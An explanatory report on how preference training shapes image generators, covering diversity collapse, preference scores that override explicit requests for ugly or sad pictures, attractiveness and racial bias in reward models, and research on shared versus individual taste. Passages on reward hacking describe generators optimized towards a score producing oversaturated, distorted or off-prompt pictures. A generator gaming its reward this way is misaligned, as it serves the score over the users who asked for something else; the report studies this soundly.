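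The direction of the KL divergence matters too. The usual penalty uses the reverse direction, which, as with distilled models, rises only slightly when the new model stops producing something the original did. *ARMOR* (2026) tracked both directions while training language models. Raising β greatly reduced the divergence in the penalised direction, but the divergence in the other direction, which is large when a model has dropped kinds of output, fell much more slowly.

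*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) reports that language models keep losing variety without the penalty, and that the penalty preserves some variety but lowers accuracy on the training tasks. In *PrAg-PO* (2026), a fairly large penalty delayed collapse in models that solve mathematics problems, but left them less accurate than the paper's own method did. These tasks have right answers, so a developer may not mind if a model settles on one good way to reach them. The same loss of variety is harder to justify in pictures, where 40% of people may have preferred what disappeared.

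Developers can also reward variety directly, often with an entropy bonus, which is largest when a model spreads its output evenly. The KL penalty already contains an entropy bonus, together with a pull towards whatever the original model produced most. If 90% of the original model's pictures are cheerful, training with the full penalty at β = 1 raises that share to 93%, while training with only an entropy bonus of the same weight lowers it to 60%. The bonus can therefore add variety that the original model lacked. But it doesn't favour sensible pictures, so if the options included random smears of colour, it would raise their share too.

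*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to the goal of maximising the average reward, which the penalty only counteracts. It proposes dividing each reward by the probability of the outcome, so that rare outcomes score higher. Suppose cheerful pictures score 6 points and sombre ones 4. A model that maximises the average would produce only cheerful pictures. With the division, if 80% of its pictures are cheerful and 20% sombre, a cheerful picture scores 7.5 and a sombre one 20, which pushes the model back towards sombre pictures. At 60% and 40%, both score 10, so there is no further push in either direction.

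This remedy has two difficulties for pictures. First, Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero, yet adding 100 to both rewards would move the balance to almost 50/50. A developer could instead use e^r as the reward, which gives 60/40 here. Second, someone must decide what counts as a kind of picture before measuring how rare each kind is. A system that balances cheerful and sombre pictures may still put the same woman in all of them.

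Wang, Wang and colleagues identify a separate cause of lost variety in DPO for images. Realistic pictures make up a tiny part of all possible arrangements of pixels, and the usual training treats steps that lead out of that part the same as steps within it. The researchers put a heavier penalty on steps that lead out, and report that the images then stay varied throughout training.

### Retraining on the pictures people pick

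Something close to preference training can also happen unplanned. Midjourney has long offered four pictures for each prompt, from which the user picks one to enlarge. The enlarged pictures end up online and in datasets, and later generators learn from them. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) analysed many rounds of this process in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*.

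In their model, the generator makes several pictures, a user picks one with probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry formula (extended to more than two options), and the next generator learns only from the picks. If users choose among a great many pictures, each round multiplies the odds of a cheerful picture by the same 1.5 as before, and the result after t rounds is exactly that of penalised training with β = 1/t. Cheerful pictures rise from 50% to 60% after one round and to 98% after ten. With four options they rise a little more slowly, to about 58% after one round and 96% after ten.

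Ferbach and colleagues proved that the average of e^r rises towards its maximum and that differences in score disappear. Only the pictures with the top score remain, in the same proportions relative to one another as at the start. Variety can survive among pictures that tie for first place, but exact ties are presumably rare if the score covers everything people notice.

They also tested the loop on small pictures from ten classes, including aeroplanes and several animals. When the score was a classifier's confidence that a picture showed an aeroplane, almost all the pictures showed aeroplanes after ten rounds. In another run, the score was the classifier's confidence in the most likely class for each picture, which was not intended to favour any class. The classes' shares still diverged, apparently because the classifier gave higher confidence scores to some classes than to others.

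The theorem needs strong conditions. Each generator must learn only from picked pictures and reproduce them perfectly, the score must have an upper limit, and all users must share the same score.

Relaxing the first condition makes a large difference. Ferbach and colleagues showed that a sufficient share of real pictures in every round keeps the generator within a fixed distance of the real data. If half of the training pictures in each round come from an even mix of cheerful and sombre ones, and users pick from many options, cheerful pictures settle at about 59% under their formula. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found the same drift towards aeroplanes, and also studied people who pick pictures to mislead the next model. Adding real pictures helped against this manipulation too, but a limited amount didn't undo it.

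The condition of a shared score matters just as much. In a two-picture comparison, both groups of ten would choose the cheerful picture 60% of the time, but their results differ when they choose among four pictures in every round. The ten nearly indifferent people drive the generator towards 100% cheerful pictures. In the divided group, six people take a cheerful picture whenever there is one, and the other four do the same with sombre pictures. Because those four keep choosing sombre pictures however rare they become, the output settles at about 68% cheerful.

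## What do preference-trained models favour, and do they override the request?

In the examples of cheerful and sombre pictures so far, the prompt didn't specify a mood. A cheerful default does little harm if users who dislike it can ask for a sombre picture and get one. But a preference model gives a single score for a picture's looks and its fit to the prompt, so a prettier picture can score higher even when it fits worse. Training on such a score could make a generator ignore what the user asked for.

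### Asking for ugly pictures

Guo and colleagues tested what happens when someone prompts for qualities that most people dislike. They took 300 captions of everyday photographs and had Qwen3-VL, a model that handles text and pictures, rewrite them. Each new prompt specified two to four qualities from a list of 12, such as poor lighting, clashing colours or negative emotion. The descriptions of these qualities came from another preference model's rating guide, which describes bad pictures for raters.

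The researchers then paired a picture made from the original caption with one made from the rewritten prompt, and had several models score both against the rewritten prompt. The ugly picture should usually score higher, because the rewritten prompt asks for ugliness. The researchers used Qwen3-VL's judgement of which picture fitted better as the correct answer, and dropped ties.

| Model | Trained on people's choices | Agreement with the judge | Area under the curve (0.5 is guessing) |
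|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | No | 97% | 0.89 |
| CLIP | No | 91% | 0.81 |
| PickScore | Yes | 85% | 0.71 |
| HPS (first version) | Yes | 84% | 0.65 |
| ImageReward | Yes | 76% | 0.71 |
| MPS | Yes | 71% | 0.58 |
| HPSv2.1 | Yes | 57% | 0.53 |
| HPSv3 | Yes | 38% | 0.39 |

HPSv3 did worse than chance at picking the image that followed the prompt. For one prompt that asked for poor lighting and a noisy, low-quality image, it scored the clean picture 11.56 and the one that followed the prompt 0.17. Several of the preference models were built from BLIP or CLIP, which only match pictures to text. BLIP and CLIP could handle these prompts, so Guo and colleagues conclude that the bias came from preference training rather than from overly complicated prompts.

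The percentages make BLIP and CLIP look better than they are. Other statistics in the same results imply that the judge chose the ugly picture in about 90% of pairs or more. A program that always picked the uglier picture, without reading the prompt, would therefore have scored about as well as CLIP. The last column corrects for this by giving the chance that a model favours the ugly picture more strongly in a pair where the judge chose it than in one where the judge didn't. BLIP and CLIP still come first and HPSv3 last, though the figures depend on a small number of pairs in which the judge chose the clean picture.

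The preference models also differ a lot from one another. PickScore agreed with the judge as often as GPT-5-Chat, which the researchers had included as a second opinion. One plausible reason is that the models' raters answered different questions. PickScore learned from Pick-a-Pic's users, who judged pictures made from their own prompts, while HPSv2.1 learned from contractors who had to put a picture's looks above its match to the prompt.

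### Negative emotions and *The Scream*

Guo and colleagues ran a separate test on emotions, because art and ordinary communication both need sadness, fear and anger. They found a bias against negative emotions, which varied between models and was strongest in HPSv3 and in DanceFlux, a preference-trained version of the generator Flux. They call the result "toxic positivity", a constant emphasis on happiness that makes other emotions seem abnormal. This is the most direct evidence so far that a preference score can push pictures towards cheerfulness.

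Real paintings also scored badly. HPSv3 gave Edvard Munch's *The Scream* 5.23, while the pictures that Google's generator Nano Banana made from the plain captions averaged 12.1, with a standard deviation of about 3. The researchers then scored about 10,000 artworks in many styles. On some of the preference models, these scored lower than pictures from early generators such as Stable Diffusion 1.4.

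These scores are weaker evidence than the paired test. Preference models learn from comparisons between pictures for the same prompt, so a 5 for one prompt isn't necessarily worse than a 12 for another. Most of the models were also trained only on AI-generated pictures. Guo and colleagues reply that the cause of the low scores doesn't matter, because a generator trained on them will avoid low-scoring styles either way. That is a fair point about generators, but the scores may still not reflect anyone's opinion of Munch, since the raters probably never judged a painting like his.

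### Ten generators

The researchers gave the same prompts to ten image generators, including several base models and one or more preference-trained versions of each. This time they scored each generator's two pictures against the *original* caption, using HPSv3 as a measure of conventional quality. A large drop in score from the first picture to the second means the generator gave up conventional quality when instructed to. Qwen3-VL separately rated the qualities requested in each prompt.

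| Generator | Kind of training | Fall in HPSv3 score | Fall in the judge's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flux Dev | Base model | 3.2 | 1.09 |
| DanceFlux | Preference | 1.1 | 0.67 |
| PrefFlux | Preference | 2.8 | 1.03 |
| Flux Krea | Preference, from a rawer version of Flux | 4.4 | 1.30 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Base model | 5.2 | 1.31 |
| Same, trained on GenEval | Following instructions | 4.9 | 1.26 |
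| Same, trained on PickScore | Preference | 2.8 | 1.12 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | Base model | 4.0 | 1.14 |
| Playground | Preference | 4.2 | 1.20 |
| Nano Banana | Compared with no base model | 9.4 | 3.26 |

DanceFlux did worst. In about 64% of cases, the picture it made from the rewritten prompt fitted that prompt no better than the picture it made from the plain caption. Its developers' method, described in *DanceGRPO*, trains a generator to score higher on preference models including HPSv2.1, so HPSv3 may exaggerate the gap between DanceFlux and Flux Dev. But the judge's ratings show a gap in the same direction.

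Most of the tests comparing a preference-trained model with its base gave p-values below 0.00001. The tests could detect only higher scores or less success in the preference-trained model, so they couldn't show that it had followed the unpopular requests better than its base.

Flux Krea fits the argument poorly, because it had the largest fall in its family despite its preference training. Guo and colleagues suggest that its developers trained it lightly, or towards a less general taste. It also started from a version of Flux without the same finishing as Flux Dev, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the starting point.

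Playground's result depends on whether we look at the drop in score or the final score. Its scores fell slightly further than those of Stable Diffusion XL, but they started higher, and its "ugly" pictures still ended up more conventional (7.1 against 4.4 on HPSv3). Someone who asked for a murky picture would presumably care more about how murky it was than how far the score had fallen.

When asked for ugly pictures, Nano Banana lowered conventional quality far more than the other generators did, and its pictures had the lowest HPSv3 score, 2.7. People also like what it makes by default. On Arena, a website where users type a prompt and vote between two pictures without knowing which generators made them, two later versions of Nano Banana ranked above every open model in September 2026. A generator that voters like can evidently still make an ugly picture on request.

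### Can Qwen3-VL judge the pictures?

Qwen3-VL both wrote the prompts and judged the results, so any quirk in how it interprets "muddy colour" could have affected both. In *What Makes a Good Generated Image?*, Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson (2026) compared people with multimodal language models as judges of generated pictures. The models matched people fairly well on overall ratings but did much worse on some individual qualities, especially incorrect anatomy. Guo and colleagues rely on ratings of individual qualities, so good overall agreement isn't enough to validate their results.

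The judge's ratings agreed with people's at a weighted kappa of 0.80, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The judge's errors are therefore unlikely to have produced the large gaps, such as the one between HPSv3 and CLIP. The small gaps between some generators are less certain. For example, PrefFlux and Flux Dev differ by only 0.06 in the judge's ratings.

### Attractive faces

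A preference score can also reward features that aren't in the prompt, such as attractiveness. In Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett's *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, people ranked attractive real faces higher even when told to judge quality. However, they rated each face's attractiveness after ranking it, so they may have given higher ratings to faces they had just placed first.

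The researchers then used the rankings to simulate a leaderboard. Leaderboards such as Arena's use Elo ratings, a system from chess in which players gain points for winning and more points for beating a stronger opponent. In one comparison, a team of less attractive real faces (34 out of 100 on average) competed against a team of more attractive AI-generated ones (68). Over 10,000 simulations, the AI team finished about 124 points ahead, which corresponds to winning about two thirds of its matches. When the real faces were more attractive, by 64 to 54, they led by only about 12 points.

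The simulation shows that looks can outweigh realism if the difference is large enough. It doesn't show that any real leaderboard is wrong by 124 points, because the researchers chose teams that were far apart and most leaderboard prompts aren't requests for a face.

To test whether preference models had learned the same bias, they edited 100 celebrity photographs, changing 40 attributes one at a time, including hair colour, age and "attractive", a label from the photo collection. Attractiveness had the strongest correlation with the score for four of the five preference models: 0.68 for HPSv2.1, 0.64 for PickScore, 0.52 for HPSv3 and 0.49 for MPS. For ImageReward it came fourth, at 0.30, and the correlation disappeared when the model was given a detailed caption for each face. This may be because ImageReward's raters were given instructions emphasising fidelity and the match to the prompt.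 Attractiveness wasn't among the top five attributes for CLIP or the LAION predictor.

Editing one attribute can accidentally change others, so correlations in unedited pictures are a useful check, and they are lower. On real photographs, the correlation between attractiveness and HPSv3's score was 0.35, so attractiveness accounts for about 12% of the variation in score. Among portraits from five generators, the correlations for four preference models ranged from 0.07 to 0.35, with the highest for portraits from Stable Diffusion 1.5, released in 2022. Attractiveness is one influence among many, but it affects nearly every comparison in the same direction, and training can amplify a small, consistent advantage.

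### Turning up the score

Mannering and his colleagues tested this build-up with ReNO, a method that leaves the generator unchanged and repeatedly adjusts the starting noise of one picture to raise the picture's score. They used the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face", with HPSv2.1 as the score. A separate model rated attractiveness from 0 to 1. Before the adjustment, pictures from the generator PixArt-α averaged 0.15, so the generator was following the prompt. After 20 steps they averaged 0.87. For SDXL-Turbo the average rose from 0.49 to 0.69.

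HPSv2.1's scores rose too, even though the faces now contradicted the prompt, so in this case the preference model did override the request. The researchers also put two generators through three rounds of ordinary preference training, one on HPSv2.1 and the other on PickScore. In both, the faces became more attractive on average, younger and more often female.

In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) applied ReNO to prompts that don't mention race or gender, such as "a photo of a doctor". They first searched for starting noise that would produce, for example, an Asian woman as the doctor, and then adjusted the noise to raise the score. With HPS, 89% of the people who weren't White at the start appeared White at the end, compared with 76% for ImageReward and 36% for CLIP. People who started out White nearly always stayed White. When they lowered the score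 instead, people of other races mostly kept their appearance, so the shift wasn't simply a side effect of disturbing the noise.

The changes in gender went both ways. With ImageReward, more than 39% of the women in pictures of people at work became men. Mannering and his colleagues, who asked only for faces and used HPSv2.1, saw 61 men become women and three women become men among 300 pictures. The prompt probably explains part of the difference. Abdel Magid and colleagues found that preference models tend to score men higher in jobs that mostly men do, and women higher in jobs that mostly women do. So the scores partly reward what is typical of the scene requested, and the kind of person they favour can differ between a portrait and a building site.

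Raising pictures' PickScore also increased the share that a classifier marked as sexual, by an average of 19 percentage points for pictures of women and 7 for pictures of men. The prompts described ordinary scenes, such as a woman holding a phone. Some of Pick-a-Pic's users presumably wanted sexual pictures, and a model that pools everyone's choices can apply that preference to requests for something else.

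### Is preference training the cause?

Guo and colleagues attribute demographic bias mainly to pretraining and aesthetic bias to training on human feedback. CLIP's results don't fit this division neatly. CLIP never trained on preference votes, yet raising its score also turned more than a third of non-White people White. Preference models that start from CLIP may inherit some of this bias and add to it. Filters such as LAION's can also introduce aesthetic bias before preference training begins.

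Training on other scores also damages pictures. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained copies of one small generator on different scores. The copy trained on HPS produced vivid, oversaturated pictures and placed objects less accurately. The copies trained only to include the right objects or to match the prompt drew plain scenes around a central object, with less variety and realism, and their beauty scores fell. All the copies sometimes drew duplicated limbs or distorted objects. When HPS scored pairs of one sound and one faulty picture, it rated the sound one higher in only 108 of 202 pairs, so a preference score is poor protection against such faults.

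However, on a separate test of how well pictures matched their prompts, the copy trained on HPS scored 0.30 against the original generator's 0.24. The original was a weak model with a lot of room for improvement, but the result shows that preference training doesn't always make a generator worse at following requests.

The effects also depend on how strongly the model is trained towards a score. *Flow-GRPO* (2025), the source of the PickScore-trained version of Stable Diffusion in the table above, compared training with and without a penalty for moving away from the base model. Without the penalty, the pictures lost most of their variety and the average PickScore was 23.41. With it, the pictures stayed varied and the average was almost as high, at 23.31. *DanceGRPO* (2025) reports that training on HPSv2.1 alone gives pictures an unnatural, "oily" look, and that adding CLIP's score keeps them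 more realistic.

The most informative comparison is in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026). Ban, Hsu and colleagues trained a preference model on about five million Arena votes, then used its scores, alone and combined with others, to train two strong image generators. One of the other scores came from a checklist of what the prompt asked for, with questions such as "Is the dog red?" that another model answered for each picture. Another penalised additions the user hadn't wanted. An automated judge then compared each trained generator with its base model on 1,000 real user prompts.

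| Scores used in training | FLUX.2-dev: wins over base | Ideogram 4: wins over base |
|---|---|---|
| Preference only | 51% | 27% |
| Checklist only | 37% | – |
| Preference and checklist | 59% | 40% |
| Preference, checklist and penalty for additions on strict prompts | 64% | 55% |

Training only on a preference score based on five million votes left FLUX.2-dev about where it started and made Ideogram 4 much worse. Training only on the checklist washed out detail and dropped some of the styles users had requested. Training on both together worked best. This suggests that the damage comes largely from optimizing too hard for any one incomplete score. The kind of damage depends on which score the developer chooses, and with preference scores it tends to be extra polish and decoration.

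The combination didn't remove the problem. Ban and colleagues examined 205 failures of the best model trained this way and found that it repeatedly added garbled text no one had requested and drifted towards photographic realism. Given a prompt for a picture in the style of Elsa Beskow, a Swedish illustrator of children's books, the base model kept to the style, but the trained model produced something closer to a photograph.

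Human voters preferred both generators after the training. On Arena, the final version of FLUX.2-dev scored 1202 points, up from 1133, so it would be expected to beat the original about 60% of the time. Ideogram 4 rose from 1204 to 1224, a smaller gain but still more than the 13-point margin of error. Ban and colleagues didn't enter a version trained only on preferences, so we don't know how voters would rate it. Arena's voters see the prompt they typed and partly want a picture that follows it, but a preference model trained on their votes apparently captures this wish less well than their liking for attractive pictures.

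### Defaults and explicit requests

Developers have a reasonable case for a pleasing default. The prompt "a kitchen" leaves the kitchen's appearance open, so the model needs a default. If most people would choose a bright, tidy kitchen, showing them a dingy one helps nobody. Developers can also argue that requests for blur, noise and bad lighting are rare, and that a model that avoids these faults will serve far more people than it frustrates. Guo and colleagues consider this objection and the argument that preference training keeps users safe.

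They accept much of this, writing that a system may reasonably favour general preferences by default, provided that it follows a user who explicitly asks for something else. They think only one of their 12 qualities, lack of clarity, could count as a technical fault, and that photographers use even blur on purpose. They compare a generator to Photoshop, which would seem absurd if it refused to blur a picture because most people like sharp ones. They also object on principle to sacrificing a minority's experience for the majority's.

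Majority preference justifies a default much better than it justifies overriding an explicit request. If 90% of people prefer bright kitchens, that is a good reason to show a bright one to someone who hasn't specified, but not to someone who has asked for a dark one, because that person has already stated their preference. The majority would lose something only if training a model to draw dark kitchens made its bright ones worse. Nano Banana's results suggest that this trade-off can be avoided, at least by a company with Google's resources.

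Safety is a separate matter. A developer can refuse to produce incitement or graphic violence whatever the user asks for. Guo and colleagues object to treating pictures that are merely sad, grotesque or frightening in the same way. ImageReward's rulebook comes close to this by counting "psychological discomfort" as harm. A charity that wants a picture of a grieving family, for example, needs the picture to cause some discomfort.

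Prompts that only imply a quality are harder cases. Someone who types "a messy student kitchen" may want real squalor or charming clutter. Guo and colleagues' test is little help here, because their prompts spelled out the unpopular qualities at length. Ban and colleagues dealt with this ambiguity in training by using a language model to sort prompts into strict, neutral and open, and penalising additions only for the strict ones. For an open prompt such as a country road in an Impressionist style, adding a woman or some flowers is a legitimate choice. Penalising additions on every prompt lowered FLUX.2-dev's win rate from 64% to 60% and sometimes left the background a flat white.

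Two of the researchers also sorted 400 prompts by hand, without seeing the model's labels. Their labels matched the model's for 78% of the prompts, or 90% when the only choice was whether a prompt was strict. So even people who have thought carefully about the categories will sometimes misread how much freedom a user meant to give. A wrong guess matters little if the user can correct it by adding "dirty dishes, dim light, no charm", but with a generator like DanceFlux, the second image may be just as clean as the first.

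## How far do people agree about pictures?

If most people prefer bright kitchens, a bright kitchen is a sensible default. But there may not be such a clear majority for other kinds of picture. Psychologists have found that people agree a good deal about faces and landscapes, less about buildings, and very little about abstract art.

### Separating shared taste from individual taste

Shared taste is the part of a person's ratings that matches other people's, and individual taste is the stable part particular to that person. To separate them, researchers have a group of people rate the same pictures. In this invented example, two people rate three pictures from 0 to 10.

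| | Lake | Street | Abstract painting | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 6 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Ben | 8 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| Mean | 7 | 5 | 3 | 5 |

The lake's mean is 2 points above the overall mean of 5, and the abstract painting's is 2 points below. These differences represent shared taste. Individual taste is how far each person's rating differs from the picture's mean. For example, Ann rates the abstract painting 2 points above its mean, and Ben rates it 2 points below. Squaring the differences and summing them over the six ratings gives 16 for shared taste and 12 for individual taste, so individual taste makes up 12/28, or 43%, of the variation.

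Two raters are too few for a real study, because their average rating would vary from picture to picture even if they had no taste in common. Researchers use dozens of raters and correct for this variation. They also have people rate each picture twice, since a rating that changes from week to week doesn't reflect a stable taste.

The psychologist Johannes Hönekopp applied this method to faces in 2006 and found that shared and individual taste mattered about equally. In *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation* (2016), Leder, Goller and colleagues repeated the method with 95 young women in Vienna, most of them psychology students. The women rated 100 men's faces and 100 abstract paintings on a seven-point scale, and again a week later. Individual taste made up 36% of taste in faces and 74% of taste in abstract paintings. A more varied group would probably have agreed less.

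Leder and colleagues asked half of the women to rate by their own taste and the other half to ignore it and judge what people in general would like. The second instruction lowered the individual share to 27% for faces and 68% for paintings. The two groups' average ratings were almost perfectly correlated for faces (0.98), but less so for paintings (0.64). So people seem to know which faces others find attractive, but have a much weaker idea of which abstract paintings others like. The contractors who ranked pictures for HPD v2 had to consider both "universal and personal" appeal. An instruction like that probably makes raters' tastes look more alike than they are.

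### Faces, landscapes, buildings and art

*Stronger shared taste for natural aesthetic domains than for artifacts* (Vessel, Maurer and colleagues, 2018) compared five kinds of picture, using different people for each. According to the Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics' *Beautiful nature* (2018), participants rated the pictures in one task and pressed keys rapidly to keep their favourites on the screen in another. In both tasks, people agreed most about faces, followed by landscapes.

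In *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic*, Bruder, Frieler and Larrouy-Maestri (2024) recalculated the results from the published data. They measured the correlation, r, between one person's ratings and the mean of everyone else's. The last column of the table converts r into the chance that the average puts two randomly chosen pictures in the same order as that person does. The conversion, ½ + arcsin(r)/π, assumes that ratings follow a bell curve.

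| Kind of picture | Correlation with everyone else's mean | Same order as the average |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | 0.85 | 82% |
| Natural landscapes | 0.60 | 70% |
| Interiors of buildings | 0.40 | 63% |
| Exteriors of buildings | 0.38 | 62% |
| Artworks | 0.31 | 60% |

For artworks, the average gives the same order only slightly more often than a coin toss, which would do so 50% of the time. The institute's own summary overstates the disagreement when it claims that one person's favourite artwork was likely to be another's least favourite, since that would require a negative correlation.

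In a second experiment, Vessel and colleagues had the same people rate landscapes and the exteriors of buildings. The raters agreed with one another more about the landscapes, but each person's own ratings were equally consistent for both. This suggests that they didn't disagree more about buildings because they rated them carelessly.

Later studies mostly support this pattern. Weinberger, Christensen and colleagues (2021) found that people's responses varied less for natural landscapes than for built environments. In *Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations are partially shared*, Bignardi, Smit and colleagues (2024) reanalysed ratings from more than 1,500 Australian twins. Differences between people accounted for 69% of the variation in ratings of abstract images, 44% for faces and 35% for scenes. People again disagreed most about abstract images, but this time they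 agreed more about scenes than about faces.

People share some taste even in painted images. In *Visual features explain dynamic aesthetic experiences across distinct movie content* (Ekinci, Buhlmann and Kaiser, 2026), 37 people watched a nature documentary and 30 watched *Loving Vincent*, an animated film in the style of van Gogh, and rated how appealing the picture was from moment to moment. A simple model based on features such as colour and symmetry could predict a viewer's ratings from the other viewers' ratings. Models trained on one film also predicted ratings of the other, with colour contributing most.

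It is less clear why people agree more about natural things. Vessel and colleagues suggest that faces and landscapes matter to everyone's daily decisions in similar ways, whereas buildings and artworks don't. Bruder and colleagues tested the idea on voices, which are as natural as faces. They expected people to agree most about lullabies and least about opera. But their 62 listeners had highly individual preferences for every style and agreed about as much on opera as on lullabies, so being natural is evidently not enough to make people agree.

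### Where individual taste comes from

Research on twins suggests that much of the variation in individual taste is real, not random error that better measurement would remove. In 2015 Laura Germine, Jeremy Wilmer and colleagues had 547 pairs of identical twins and 214 pairs of same-sex non-identical twins rate 200 faces. Wellesley College's *New Study Shows Opinions About Beauty Are Shaped By Past Experiences* (2015) reports that about half of the preferences of two randomly chosen people didn't overlap. Identical twins, who share their genes and usually their upbringing, also differed a lot. The researchers concluded that individual taste in faces comes mainly from experiences that even twins don't share, though they couldn't identify which ones.

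Genes have some influence on how people rate pictures. In the reanalysis by Bignardi and colleagues, which averaged over faces, scenes and abstract images, ratings correlated at 0.64 between identical twins, 0.60 between non-identical twins and 0.54 between unrelated people. Even identical twins therefore agreed only slightly more than unrelated people did.

### Reliable averages can hide disagreement

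Two random halves of a large group of raters will usually produce almost the same average ratings, even if individual raters agree much less with each other. *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure* describes ratings of a standard set of images in which the two halves' averages correlated at 0.976, but one participant's ratings correlated with another's at only about 0.40.

Both figures can be true because individual differences cancel out in a large group. If two people's ratings correlate at r, the reliability of the average from n people is

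reliability = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

For the abstract paintings in the Vienna study, r was about 0.2. With 48 raters, the formula gives a reliability of 0.92, the same as Leder and colleagues found. With about 210 raters, the number who voted on a typical photograph in AVA, the reliability would be 0.98 even if those voters agreed as little as the women in Vienna did about abstract art. So a predictor can learn a group's average very accurately and still be poor at predicting what any one member likes.

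### Are average faces the most attractive?

These studies average people's ratings, whereas Galton averaged the faces themselves and noticed that his composites looked better than the people in them. In 1990 the psychologists Judith Langlois and Lori Roggman tested this by blending digitized photographs of students by computer and having adults judge both the blends and the originals. The adults rated the blends as more attractive than almost all of the individual faces, and the ratings rose as more faces went into a blend.

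This seems to support the idea that people like the average. But blending also removes spots and wrinkles, and Leder and colleagues list smooth skin, youth and averageness among the features people associate with facial beauty. Some of the blends' appeal could therefore come from their smooth skin rather than their average proportions.

In 1994 David Perrett and colleagues showed that the average face shape isn't the most attractive. They compared the average shape of a set of women's faces with the average of only the most attractive faces in the set. People preferred the attractive average, and liked it even more when the researchers exaggerated its differences from the overall average. White and Japanese observers preferred changes in the same direction. Rhodes (2006), in *The Evolutionary Psychology of Facial Beauty*, also reports agreement across cultures, and takes it as evidence against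 the view that standards of beauty are purely cultural.

Suppose the jaw is 100 units wide in the average face and 96 in the attractive average. Exaggerating the difference by half gives 100 + 1.5 × (96 − 100), or 94. Guidance uses the same calculation, with the blank prediction in place of the average face and the prompted prediction in place of the attractive average. A generator that works this way can produce faces that people like more than the average face but that few real people have.

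The appeal of averages also depends on faces having the same parts in roughly the same places, so a computer can line them up and blend them into another face. Landscapes and street scenes don't line up, which is why Goree's blends turned grey.

### The most wanted paintings

Komar and Melamid instead asked people which features they liked and combined the most popular ones. They knew the problem from the Soviet Union where, as Getty's *Where is the Line Between Us?* recounts, artists were supposed to make art for the masses, but it was unclear how they could know what the masses wanted.

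For the artists' American poll, the Boston firm Marttila & Kiley telephoned a random sample of adults in December 1993, and a typical interview took 24 minutes, according to Dia Center for the Arts' *USA's Most Wanted*. People with more interest in art were less likely to have one firm preference and more likely to say that their opinion would depend on the particular work.

*America's Most Wanted* (1994) is a realistic landscape with a blue lake under a blue sky. The S&B, a student newspaper, also mentions deer at the water's edge, a group of children and George Washington standing alone. Washington is there because 56% of people preferred historical figures to recent ones. But that question began "If you prefer famous people", and half had already said that it made no difference whether the people in a painting were famous or ordinary.

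The table lists seven of the most popular answers from Dia Center for the Arts' *List of USA Survey Results*. The last column gives the share of people who would have chosen that answer and all the answers above it if the choices were independent.

| Answer | Share who chose it | Share who chose it and all those above |
|---|---|---|
| Outdoor scenes | 88% | 88% |
| As simple as possible | 71% | 62% |
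| Traditional style | 64% | 40% |
| Realistic, like a photograph | 60% | 24% |
| Lakes, rivers and oceans | 49% | 12% |
| A festive mood | 49% | 6% |
| Blue as favourite colour | 44% | 2.5% |

By this calculation, only about 25 of the 1,001 people gave all seven answers. The true number is probably higher, because someone who likes traditional paintings is more likely to like realistic ones too. But it can't be more than 44% of people, the share who chose blue, so the painting matched all the stated wishes of only a minority.

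### Why popular features can make an unpopular picture

A picture made from the most popular features can even lose to its exact opposite. Suppose five people judge a picture by how many of its features suit them. Two want a lake, deer and a famous person. One wants only the lake, one only the deer, and one only the famous person. Each feature has the support of three people, so the "most wanted" picture includes all three features. But the three people who want only one feature would each find two they don't want, so they would prefer a picture with none of them.

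How much someone likes one feature of a picture can also depend on its other features. Someone can like lakes and portraits of presidents without wanting a president beside a lake. Even a single person's answers may not combine well. In the American poll, 60% wanted paintings to look as much like photographs as possible, and 53% preferred visible brush-strokes to a smooth, photograph-like surface, so at least 13% must have given both answers.

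When people could describe a whole picture, they were more specific. At meetings the artists held in Ithaca, New York, one person wanted an old farm on a hillside and another wanted a painting of all four seasons, according to The Attic's *Art by Popular Demand*. *Komar and Melamid's Handmade Version of AI-generated Art*, by the artist Seemel (2026), compares such answers to the prompts people now give image generators. Counting votes for each feature separately loses the combinations people had in mind.

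This limits how much we can learn about generators from the polls. In preference training, raters compare whole pictures, so they can reject a president beside a lake. But they can only judge pictures that a generator has already made, and these may never include the old farm on a hillside.

### Why so many blue landscapes?

Most of the paintings from the 14 countries look much alike. Russia's is also a landscape with blue water and sky, but Getty notes that it has Jesus in place of George Washington. FAD Magazine's *Recipe for Popul(ar/ist) Art* lists water, trees, people and animals among the features that respondents liked across ten countries. The Netherlands was an exception. Its painting is abstract because 43% voted for abstraction, according to the journalist Mic Moroney.

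The polls also partly support the idea that people want cheerful pictures. Seemel reports that nearly two thirds of respondents worldwide agreed with "I only like art that makes me happy", while a quarter disagreed. In the United States, though, respondents preferred festive paintings to serious ones by only 49% to 37%.

The philosopher Denis Dutton thought people had evolved to like such landscapes, because open ground with water, trees and animals offered our ancestors food and safety. The critic Arthur Danto thought it more likely that people had learned to like them from the calendars and prints in homes all over the world.

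Similar answers from Kenya would be good evidence that these preferences evolved if Kenyans hadn't seen the calendars. But the 500 people in Dia Center for the Arts' *Kenya's Most Wanted* all lived in Nairobi, Mombasa or Kisumu, so they had probably seen plenty of printed pictures. *Chromatic and spatial image statistics predict infants' visual preferences* compared how long infants looked at van Gogh's landscapes with how pleasant adults found them, and found a small but real overlap. Learning could therefore explain much of what adults like, although infants may look at things for reasons other than liking them.

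The preference for blue could come from experience most people share. *The interplay of objective and subjective factors in empirical aesthetics* (Chamberlain, 2022) describes a theory that people like colours they associate with things they like, such as clear skies and clean water. The theory predicted colour preferences very well among Western participants, but not among the Himba of Namibia. Chamberlain warns more generally that even a very reliable preference can come from shared exposure rather than being inborn.

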